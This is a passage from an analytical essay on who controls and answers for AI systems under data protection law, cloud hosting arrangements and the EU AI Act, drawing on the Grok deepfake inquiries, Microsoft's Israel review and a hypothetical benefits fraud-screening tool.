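The ICO argues that a developer has already made many of the decisions that determine how such a model will handle data, including the choice of training data, design, safeguards and distribution method. A business that uses the model may lack "meaningful control and influence" over everything that happens to the data. The ICO therefore considers joint control more likely where both parties keep shared objectives or influence during use, and thinks many developers of closed models are unlikely to qualify as processors at that stage.

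Streams was a different kind of product from a language model. Suleyman and King described AI-powered alerts as something the app might have in the future, and the hospital could describe in advance what it wanted the software to do with a test result. Someone who asks a language model a free-form question has much less idea how it will reach an answer.

The ICO received 16 responses. Seven came through its survey, and five of those agreed with its initial analysis. Technology companies mostly did not agree. They accepted that they were controllers while developing a model, but said they had too little influence over its later use to be controllers at that stage. Several also argued that a customer who fine-tunes a model has a separate purpose and is a separate controller. The ICO kept its position. It also rejected the suggestion that, because customers would benefit too, a developer could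 remain a processor while using their data to improve its own models.

The developers' argument about purposes has some merit. In the benefits case, the developer decided how the base model works, but it has no apparent interest in whether a particular claimant is paid. To have control under the Board's guidance, it would need to help decide both why and how the system is used, and its influence is almost entirely over how. The ICO's reasoning is more persuasive when applied to the vendor, which chose the base model, wrote the prompt and kept both the prompt and the fine-tuning files from the agency. Because the agency knows so little about the tool, it can hardly be the only one deciding how it works.

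### The Grok inquiries

In 2026, several regulators investigated different companies over the same images, which were made by the AI chatbot Grok. xAI developed Grok, which is available on the social media platform X. In late December 2025, users began prompting it to make sexualized images of real people, including children. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images in eleven days.

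In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X Corp. operates the X platform and provides the version of Grok built into it. xAI operates the standalone Grok app and website, as well as the @Grok account, which replies publicly when someone tags it in a thread on X. The two have been sister companies since March 2025. In the UK and the EU, regulators deal with an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, as the provider of X.

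| Inquiry | Companies named | What the regulator is asking | Published position, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection | X's Irish company and xAI | Did they handle personal data lawfully in developing and deploying Grok? | No view on infringement (February 3) |
| Irish data protection | X's Irish company | Did it meet its GDPR duties for images made and published on X? | Inquiry opened (February 17) |
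| UK online safety | X's Irish company | Did it assess and limit illegal content on X? | Open, with a narrower scope (October 14) |
| Canadian privacy | X Corp. and xAI | Did they have valid consent and an appropriate purpose? | Both broke the law; not resolved (June 11) |

The ICO (2026) named both companies because it was examining Grok's development as well as its deployment, including whether Grok had adequate safeguards built in. This fits the ICO's position on generative AI that a developer's early design choices can make the developer responsible for later use.

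Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), the lead regulator for X's Irish company across the EU, opened its inquiry into that company alone and limited it to Grok's functions within the X platform. Its announcement contains no finding about xAI, so xAI's absence from the inquiry is not a ruling that xAI was not a controller.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was applying the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers particular kinds of service regardless of who decides why and how they are used. These are mainly services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is plainly in the first group. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that a chatbot that talks to one user at a time and doesn't search the web generally falls outside the Act unless it can produce pornography. Ofcom therefore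 could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although it was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

The company that built the image generator therefore avoided an investigation that its sister company faced. *X marks the spot* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, called this a regulatory gap and reported that on February 16 the government promised an amendment to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbot providers.

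Ofcom narrowed the case further in the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X. After the company fixed this, Ofcom stopped investigating the duties concerning children without deciding whether X had met them. It is still investigating whether X did enough about illegal content, including intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and plans another update before the end of the year.

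The Canadian commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has gone furthest. His office assessed each company separately and did not have to sort them into controllers and processors, because Canada's private-sector privacy law applies to any organization that collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activity. It found that both companies had broken the law, because neither had valid consent from the people in the images and a reasonable person would not have considered the practice appropriate.

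The office also found a gap between the two companies' assessments of privacy risk. X Corp. had assessed an earlier image model but did not update its assessment for the new one until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it considered just another way to reach existing services. Most of the images that caused concern came through that account.

The privacy commissioner's office recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the office's findings and declined to suspend the tool, but promised quarterly reports and independent audits, according to *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The current law does not give Dufresne, the commissioner, the power to order them to do more.

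The European Commission opened another case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. The Commission had not announced an outcome when she wrote on December 3.

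### How well the test works for AI

X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian office that users decided why and how the system was used. A user chose the photograph, typed the request and wanted the result, so X Corp. described the use of personal information as "initiated and determined by the user". This applies the decision test to one image at a time. The office looked at the service as a whole and replied that the companies had developed, deployed and hosted the tool and made it available to users as part of a business.

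The office's answer is more convincing, because the companies chose to offer image editing to millions of people and chose what safeguards to launch it with. But the dispute shows that nobody can say who decided without specifying which decision. In fraud screening, for example, an agency decides to screen, a vendor decides what counts as suspicious, and a caseworker decides to suspend a payment. A company that wants to avoid responsibility will describe the decision at whatever level makes someone else responsible.

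The test also applies only to personal data. It works well for benefits claims, patient records and photographs of real people. But if a model gave a water company bad advice about how much chlorine to add, there might be no personal data involved, and so no controller for a data protection regulator to pursue. Investigators could still ask who had decided to rely on the model, but they would need another law to act on the answer.

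A more common complaint is that the test makes almost everyone a joint controller. The law firm Bristows, in *Controllers, processors and everyone in between*, sees only a fine line between joint and separate controllers when their purposes are closely linked, which they usually are in an AI supply chain. One trade body warned the ICO that the stronger of two joint controllers could push its obligations onto the weaker one.

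Defenders of joint control reply that it doesn't mean equal responsibility. The Board and the ICO both stress this. In the Fashion ID ruling, for example, the retailer answered for sending the data but not for what Facebook did next. Bristows objects in turn that if each party answers only for its own failures, the label of joint controller may not change much.

Treating the agency and the vendor as joint controllers would still make a difference to the claimants whose payments stopped in March, even if it didn't settle how to divide the blame. People can exercise their data protection rights against any joint controller, whatever the controllers have agreed between themselves. A claimant could therefore ask the vendor directly what data it had used, without first persuading the agency to find out. The controllers' agreement doesn't bind regulators either.

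The Board's treatment of standard services is harder to defend. In its example, a cloud company offers storage on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and the Board concludes that the customer is the controller because it decided to use the service. McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, had asked the Board to clarify how much influence technology providers have when power is clearly imbalanced. The Board's answer is reasonable for plain storage, since the customer knows what it is getting. But with a language model, the customer's "decision" can amount to accepting terms it couldn't change for a system it couldn't inspect. That brings back the weakness of relying on contracts, which the test was supposed to avoid.

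Finally, the companies under investigation hold most of the facts about who decided. xAI told the Canadian office that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made with its standalone service. X Corp. reported that "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, but did not give the starting figure. Regulators can gather some evidence themselves. Ofcom, for instance, announced a test of X and Grok using its own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). But such tests show what a system does, and rarely who chose to make it work that way. In the benefits case, the only proof of who set the threshold at 80 might be an old email between the vendor and the agency.

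Even good evidence about who made the decisions may not show who could fix a problem. On January 8, 2026, xAI blocked the @Grok account from making sexualized images of real people. On January 14, it extended the block to the standalone service and to the version built into X. An investigator who looked only for the company that chose to offer the version built into X would have named X Corp. and could have missed that xAI changed how that version behaved.

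## The view that control is the technical power to see, change or stop the system

On the technical view, control is the power to see what a system is doing, change it or switch it off. xAI used this kind of power when it blocked Grok's harmful images. An organization without that power isn't operating the system, even if a contract names the organization as the operator or its director chose the system.

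The best argument for this view is that if the fraud-screening tool starts flagging the wrong people on a Friday evening, the claimants need someone who can change the prompt or the threshold, or turn the tool off. An official who signed the contract but can only leave the vendor a voicemail can't help them until the vendor responds.

Technical powers are also easier to check than intentions. Even if nobody can prove who set the threshold at 80, investigators can find out which accounts are able to change it.

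The paperwork can also lead an investigator to the wrong company. A customer can rent Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Amazon Web Services (AWS) in two ways, and pays through AWS for both. If the customer uses Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model, sets the usage limits and processes the data. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the other product, in which Anthropic does all of this and AWS handles only logins and billing. An investigator who started from the bill would go to AWS either way, but AWS would not have the prompts for the second product.

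### The seven powers in each hosting arrangement

The table lists the usual holder of each power. "Customer" means the organization that obtained the model. In the benefits case, that is the vendor.

| Power | Developer's own service | Cloud platform | Customer's closed network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change or replace the weights | Developer | Developer or platform; customer for its own fine-tuned version | Whoever can install new files | Anyone, in their own copy |
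| Set the system prompt | Customer, beneath the developer's baseline rules | Customer, beneath the same rules | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Connect tools and data | Customer | Customer | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Grant accounts | Developer, then customer | Platform, then customer | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Read prompts and outputs | Developer and customer | Customer, plus the platform, the developer or both | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
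| Stop the system | Developer or customer | Platform or customer, and often the developer | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Act on the output | Whoever uses it | Whoever uses it | Whoever uses it | Whoever uses it |

A developer has the most power when it runs the model itself and the least when it has published the weights. The dispute over Claude on classified US networks centers on how much power the developer keeps when the model runs on a customer's closed network. Cloud platforms are the hardest to classify because the division of powers differs between platforms and between models on the same platform, and can change within months.

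### Who can read the prompts

AWS originally kept model developers out of Bedrock. It runs their models in separate accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. In June 2026 it made an exception for two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted either model had to turn on a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which could keep them for 30 days and have people review them. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern.

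By November, AWS had replaced Anthropic as the outside company that could read the prompts of customers who had switched on the old setting. The change happened within five months and required no action from those customers. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts for up to 30 days, its staff may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them.

Anthropic can't read the prompts itself, but it still has some influence because it requires human review of them as a condition of supplying the model. Other developers have different arrangements. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its software flags, and it checks that traffic automatically, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

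Microsoft sells models through Microsoft Foundry, a catalogue on its Azure cloud. It tells customers that OpenAI cannot see the prompts they send to the OpenAI models sold there. Microsoft's software looks for abuse, and its employees may read samples that the software flags. Claude is in the same catalogue, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates the service, even when it runs on Microsoft's machines, and reviews content that its own safety systems flag.

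On the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for the most capable outside models and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over these logs. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic. With the same model, therefore, AWS can see a customer's prompts on Bedrock, Anthropic can on Foundry, and both Google and Anthropic can on Google's platform.

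In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a plan to divide the power to read logs still further. A customer could store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software would scan them for misuse, and the customer's staff would review whatever it flagged. No Anthropic employee would need to read a prompt, but Anthropic would still largely determine what counted as suspicious. Anthropic can also block requests without keeping a record of them. According to its *Covered Models*, its usage policy, real-time filters and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, even for customers it has exempted from data retention.

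### Who can retire or replace a version

In the benefits case, the developer retired its old model in February and the vendor had to fine-tune the new one. On Bedrock, requests to a retired model fail, and AWS does not automatically move the customer to another model. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models and 45 days for others. The failure is inconvenient but obvious, because the tool stops working and somebody has to choose a replacement.

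Microsoft can replace a model while the customer's tool keeps running. It normally retires a model 18 months after launch, gives at least 60 days' notice, and then upgrades many deployments automatically. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and moved customers on its regional "Standard" service to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available on that service. A fraud tool that used one of those versions would have kept producing scores, but with a different model.

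Customers can upgrade early, upgrade only at retirement, or never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date, but they cannot postpone that date. Fine-tuned models get more time. Microsoft plans to keep running customers' fine-tuned copies of one of those GPT-4o versions until October 2027, 18 months after it retired the original.

Sometimes the developer decides when its models are retired from another company's cloud. Claude models in Foundry follow Anthropic's retirement schedule, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows OpenAI's terms, including its exceptions for safety. In these cases, the developer can end the service even though it may not be able to read what passes through it.

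### Who holds the encryption keys

An encrypted file is unreadable without the right key, so whoever holds the key has a say in who can use the file. A Bedrock customer that has fine-tuned a model can encrypt it with a key the customer manages. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, the customer can withdraw the service's access to that key at any time. This should prevent AWS from loading the model, which lets the customer turn the model off without asking AWS.

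But others may still be able to read a customer's data when the customer holds the encryption key. A model generally has to work on readable text, so the key protects stored prompts better than prompts the model is answering. Google does not use customers' keys to encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs, so withdrawing a key would not stop Google from reading those logs.

### How an auditor tests the claims

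Nearly all of this information comes from the companies' own documentation, and an auditor should check how much of it is true of a particular system. For the fraud tool, the auditor could begin by listing every account that can edit the prompt, change the threshold, connect a database or give others permissions. The list should include accounts that belong to software and to the vendor's support staff. Checking only current permissions isn't enough, because some people hold them only briefly. Microsoft's reviewers, for example, can open a customer's flagged prompts only after a team manager approves the request, so they might not appear on a list of permanent administrators.

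The auditor would then trace how an update reaches the running system. For example, the auditor could have the vendor make a harmless change, such as starting every written reason with the word "Because", and note who had to approve it and how long it took to appear at the agency. This would show who can change the prompt but not who can change the model, so the auditor would also have to check the deployment's upgrade setting. If that setting allows automatic upgrades, Microsoft can replace the model without any action by the vendor or the agency.

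A shutdown test is best run at a quiet hour with invented claims. The agency asks for the tool to stop, and the auditor times how long scores keep arriving, which may be longer than anyone expects. Anthropic tells customers that they can run Claude on several platforms and switch when one fails, so closing the vendor's Bedrock account might only send the claims to another platform. The auditor should also check who can turn the tool back on.

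Network connections show only where the data goes first. The auditor can compare the addresses the tool contacts with the suppliers named in the contract, and ask about any that don't match. Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS use different addresses, so the auditor could tell which one the tool uses. This check would not work as well on Foundry, where Claude has the same form of Microsoft address whether it runs on Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's. The auditor would have to open the deployment's settings to see whose machines it uses.

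These tests are much better at checking the customer's side than the supplier's. *Amazon Bedrock*, a guide from the UK's environment department, Defra, describes how customers can obtain a record of who made each request, when and from which internet address. If Microsoft has agreed not to store a customer's prompts for abuse review, the customer can check a setting to confirm that storage is off. But neither check shows which of the platform's engineers could gain access. To learn that, the customer has to rely on an independent audit of the platform or the company's own statements.

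### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025, after employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of its technology in Gaza, Microsoft had to investigate without looking at the customer's files. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft admitted that the reviewers could not see what the ministry did with Microsoft software on its own servers, or what it did on clouds run by other companies.

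On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review, which it gave to the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from an independent consultancy.

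In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees that the company had never opened the ministry's content, since its privacy commitments ruled this out in such an investigation. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's account, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

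Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that the company could not get without breaking its commitments to customers. The review was still under way at the time.

Supporters of the technical view can point out that Microsoft was able to end the services, whatever the ministry wanted. But being able to stop a system doesn't mean being able to decide how it is used. An electricity company could shut down the same data centre, and nobody would say that it operates the software inside. Microsoft could cut off the storage, but there is no evidence that it chose whose calls to record or what to do with them.

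The case also shows a problem with saying that a party controls a system only if it can see it. A supplier could then reduce its responsibility by promising not to look. Microsoft had a good reason for its promise, since hospitals and banks would be reluctant to store files with a company that opened them whenever someone made an allegation. But because of the promise, Microsoft depended on journalists to learn of a possible breach that it had the power to end.

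### Could, may and did

Suppose an engineer at the vendor lowers the fraud tool's threshold from 80 to 70 one night without telling anyone. The next morning, caseworkers suspend payments to people whom the tool would have passed the day before. On the technical view, the engineer was in control, which is useful to know because the vendor needs to revoke that login. The contract view treats the engineer as an intruder, which doesn't help the claimants. But an account that mentions only the engineer's access leaves out that the change was unauthorized and that the vendor had left the access open.

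By contrast, the agency's director may suspend the tool at any time under the contract, but she has no administrator's login and must call the vendor to do it. If the vendor's staff always switch it off within ten minutes, her phone call works almost as well as a switch. If they want written confirmation and take three days, a tool that screens 400 claims a day will process another 1,200 before it stops. A strict version of the technical view gives her no control in either case. That can't be right, since most people who run large organizations do so by telling others what to do. A looser version could count orders that people reliably obey as control, but an auditor would have to study how the vendor's staff respond to orders as well as the vendor's software.

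When a customer accepts Google's terms for the most capable outside models, the person who clicks must confirm that they have authority to bind their organization, and their account must have a particular technical permission. Google's software can check the permission, but Google relies on the person's word for the authority. An engineer with the permission could therefore accept terms that only the director had authority to accept, while a director without it could not accept them.

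A better approach is to ask whether a party could use each power, whether it was allowed to, and whether it did. Tests of the running system show what a party could do. Contracts, laws and approvals show what it was allowed to do. Records of particular actions show what it did, although how much an access log can prove is a separate problem.

| Party and action | Could | May | Did |
|---|---|---|---|
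| Anthropic reads Bedrock prompts under the old sharing setting, November 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft opens the Israeli ministry's files, 2025 | Not established | No, under its privacy commitments | No |
| Microsoft disables the ministry's services, 2025 | Yes | Yes, to enforce its terms | Yes, after the press report |
| Engineer lowers the threshold to 70 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Director suspends the fraud tool | Only through the vendor | Yes | Only once the vendor acts |

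An auditor who checked only the data-sharing setting in Bedrock could wrongly report that Anthropic was receiving the agency's prompts, when AWS held them. Customers who switched on data sharing in June may still have that setting, and it still appears to give consent to send prompts to Anthropic. AWS says the setting "grants a permission that is not exercised", because Bedrock no longer supports the sharing.

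## The view that whoever shapes or modifies the model shares control of it

On the broadest view of control, every organization that shaped the model shares control of what it does. The developer and the vendor had settled much of what the fraud-screening tool would do before any caseworker logged in. The developer's training affected how well the model reads a badly scanned payslip and how readily it treats an unusual household as suspicious. The vendor then fine-tuned it on old case files, which made it more likely to flag the kinds of claim that past caseworkers had doubted. The agency can decide when to use the tool, but it can't easily undo the effects of this training.

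Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives an example from US health care. The designers of software that selects patients for extra care used past medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. A hospital could have followed the supplier's instructions exactly and still passed over patients who needed extra care, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

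Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The manufacturer chooses how to weight the die, but not how any particular roll lands. Similarly, a developer's training makes some sentences more likely than others, but the developer doesn't choose the sentence that the fraud tool writes about a claimant. Hilbert would hold each party responsible according to how specifically it intended the result and whether it could have foreseen that kind of harm. The developer could foresee that its model would sometimes invent facts, but only someone closer to the agency could foresee that it would penalize people with gaps in their employment records.

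### Contribution, knowledge and the capacity to prevent harm

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, published in July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how regulation works. Regulators usually assume that an organization understands and can control the risks of its own activity. With AI, that understanding is divided between the developer, which knows how its model tends to fail, and the deploying organization, which knows how the model will be used. Neither has both the knowledge and the control that regulators assume, so a rule that puts the whole burden on the deploying organization holds it responsible for risks it may be unable to understand or prevent.

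The paper instead proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The deploying organization would still bear the main responsibility because it governs the service in which the AI acts. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, but this is less of a concern than it might have been because the proposal would subject suppliers to more regulation.

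The agency's new wage database shows how these criteria work. The agency contributed to the wrongful suspensions by connecting the database, and it was in a good position to know that the records were full of gaps. The vendor knew that its prompt treated gaps as a warning sign. Either could have prevented the harm by telling the other. The developer also contributed by retiring the old model. But it knew nothing about the database and could not have stopped anyone from connecting it, so its share of the responsibility for this failure should be small.

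Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses the criteria of control, foreseeability and capability, and adds a fourth, benefit, under which those who profit from AI should pay part of the cost of making it safe. A bank that saves money by automating credit decisions, for example, should spend some of the savings on training staff and monitoring the results. For a system's accuracy, Teichmann would have the developer train a robust model and disclose its limits, the vendor test it for the intended task, and the deploying organization monitor its performance.

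Teichmann thinks this gives no party a task it can't perform and lets none avoid responsibility by blaming another. That seems too optimistic, because the criteria can conflict. A small volunteer group that publishes an open model has complete control over the model's training, but may earn nothing from it and be unable to afford serious testing. Teichmann points out that the EU AI Act makes allowances for small providers, but doesn't explain how to weigh the four criteria when they conflict.

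There is also an economic case for including everyone who can reduce the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce it most cheaply, and that if several parties can help, any party exempt from liability will invest too little. Suppose the vendor could halve wrongful suspensions with $20,000 of testing, while the agency would need $200,000 of extra staff time to do the same. If only the agency is liable, the vendor has little reason to run the tests unless the agency demands them, and the agency may not know the tests exist.

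However, tying responsibility to knowledge can reward ignorance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that an organization that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself, while one that monitors minimally can plausibly claim it didn't know. Microsoft's promise not to look at its customers' files raises the same difficulty. Hilbert's standard reduces the incentive to stay ignorant because it covers what a party should have known as well as what it did know, but someone would still have to decide how much each party should have found out.

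UK financial regulation already reaches some suppliers. The Financial Conduct Authority requires a firm that outsources important work to ensure that its supplier discloses significant developments, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data. The Treasury can also bring a supplier under direct supervision by designating it a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. But this power is meant for large-scale disruption, and would do little to help a customer whose bank wrongly refused a loan because of a flaw in a model that was otherwise working normally.

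### Liability by layer

Under the contribution approach, investigators weigh each party's part after a failure, and several parties can share responsibility for the same mistake. In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed a public register of layers, which would settle more of this in advance. Investigators would only have to find the layer that failed and look up who held it.

This would be quicker, and it would make responsibility harder to sign away. A vendor would still be responsible for its fine-tuning even if it recorded the agency as the owner of the finished tool, because the paper holds that owning a deployed system doesn't make a party responsible for layers it cannot control. The registrar would have to be independent of the companies that operate AI systems. A company called Nooriam developed the register's technical protocols and maintains them for now, although the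 paper suggests a standards body could take over. The paper lists testing the whole arrangement in practice among its open questions.

A register lists the layers of an AI system as separate entries, but the layers can overlap. When the vendor fine-tunes a model, it often changes the same weights that the developer trained. Even if the register correctly listed the developer as the holder of the base model and the vendor as the holder of the fine-tuned one, investigators would still have to work out whose training caused a bad score.

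### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties by role. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under the provider's own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. The Act has a separate role for providers of *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

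If the benefits agency were in the EU, the developer would be the provider of the model, the vendor would be the provider of the fraud tool, and the agency would be the deployer. The tool would almost certainly count as *high-risk*, because the Act's high-risk category includes systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw benefits. The vendor would have to manage the tool's risks, document it, design it so that people could oversee it, and show that it met the Act's requirements before selling it. The agency would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, check that the data it fed in, including the wage database, was suitable, keep the tool's logs, and stop using it if a serious risk appeared.

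These roles can change. Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It makes a *substantial modification* to such a system, and the system remains high-risk. This generally means a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
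- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The agency could therefore become a provider by selling the fraud tool to other agencies under its own brand, or by rebuilding how the tool calculates scores. It could also become one without changing any software, by using an ordinary office chatbot to decide whose benefits to stop. Connecting the wage database might be a substantial modification if the vendor had never planned for the tool to use such data, but not if the vendor had designed it to accept new databases.

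The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must still give the new provider the information and technical help it needs, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that one company's modification can create work for others along the chain, including companies that had stayed out of high-risk uses. The intended purpose of a general-purpose system can also be hard to determine, which makes it harder to tell when someone has changed that purpose.

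Article 25 only partly follows the idea that responsibility belongs to those who shape a system. A company that puts its logo on the fraud tool becomes the provider without changing how the tool works, though in that case the Act lets the companies allocate the duties differently by contract. A change of purpose is mainly a decision about why to use the system, which is closer to the test in data protection law.

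The high-risk duties and Article 25 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as public benefits, hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

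### The one-third guideline for modified models

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model might also become a provider of the model itself. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't settle when this happens. The European Commission tried to settle it in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

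The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission uses computation as an indicator of such a change. A modifier counts as a provider if its added training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

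The unit of training computation is the *floating-point operation*, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step by a computer. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of weights by the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. If the fraud tool's base model has 70 billion weights and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for modifiers is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

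The vendor fine-tunes this model on 200,000 old case files of about 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of about 600 million tokens. The table compares this with two larger projects, one by a legal publisher and one by a technology company that wants the model to work well in dozens of new languages. The last column applies the Commission's fallback test, which is for modifiers that don't know the original figure.

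| Modification | Tokens | Added computation | Share of original | Provider of the model? | Provider if the original figure is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's case files | 600 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.004% | No | No |
| Publisher's court records | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.7% | No | Yes |
| Technology company's new languages | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | Yes | Yes |

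The vendor is far below the threshold, which it would reach only by training on 5 trillion tokens, or about five billion case files. It would still be the provider of a high-risk system, the fraud tool, and would be responsible for how the tool worked with the fine-tuned model inside. The one-third test determines only whether the vendor also takes on a model provider's duties.

The fallback applies when a modifier can't be expected to know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it. The threshold then becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if it is a model with systemic risk.

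These substitutes are usually stricter than the main test, because they use the minimum size for each category of model instead of the model's actual size. The publisher in the table becomes a provider only if it can't find out or estimate what the original training took. A developer that keeps this figure secret could therefore leave its customer with extra legal duties, although the customer would have good reason to ask for the figure before starting.

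A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added, publish a summary of that data, and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

It can be unclear who modified a model. A customer may supply the fine-tuning examples while the developer runs the training on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights. The Commission says in its guidelines that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them counts as the modifier. Here the Commission relies on the technical view of control.

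### Why the Commission chose a simple threshold

The Commission says in its FAQ that a company that adapts a model should become a provider only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. A company can usually estimate how much computation it will use before it starts training, but it can't know how the model's behaviour will change until afterwards.

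The Commission also expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly and to use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It argues that when someone modifies a model with systemic risk this heavily, the original developer can't reasonably foresee how the risks will change, so it would make little sense to rely on the developer's safety assessment.

The threshold is relative because training a large model on new text takes more computation than training a small model on the same text. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes an earlier proposal from the Commission's AI Office that used a fixed figure of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models. The publisher in the table would easily have exceeded that figure, but someone who trained a much smaller model on the same court records might not have.

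The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test and says it may change its approach as the technology develops. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### What computation misses

Computation measures how much training took place, but it is a weak measure of how far the model's behaviour changed. The technology company's training on 6 trillion tokens might barely change the model's judgments about English-language benefit claims, while the vendor's training on 600 million tokens, all from benefit decisions, could change whose payments stop. The vendor's instruction to treat employment gaps as a warning sign involved no training, so it counts as zero under the test.

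Wang and colleagues accept that computation is easy to verify, but consider it a poor guide to the harm a system may cause. They point out that developers have achieved large gains in performance with simple changes and much less computation. They also warn that companies may design around a technical definition. When the EU restricted crops made with one genetic technique, some seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be no safer.

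An alternative is to measure behaviour directly. A report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, discusses comparing a model's capabilities, or its answers to individual questions, before and after a modification. For the fraud tool, an auditor could run 10,000 old claims through the model before and after fine-tuning and count how many scores crossed the threshold of 80.

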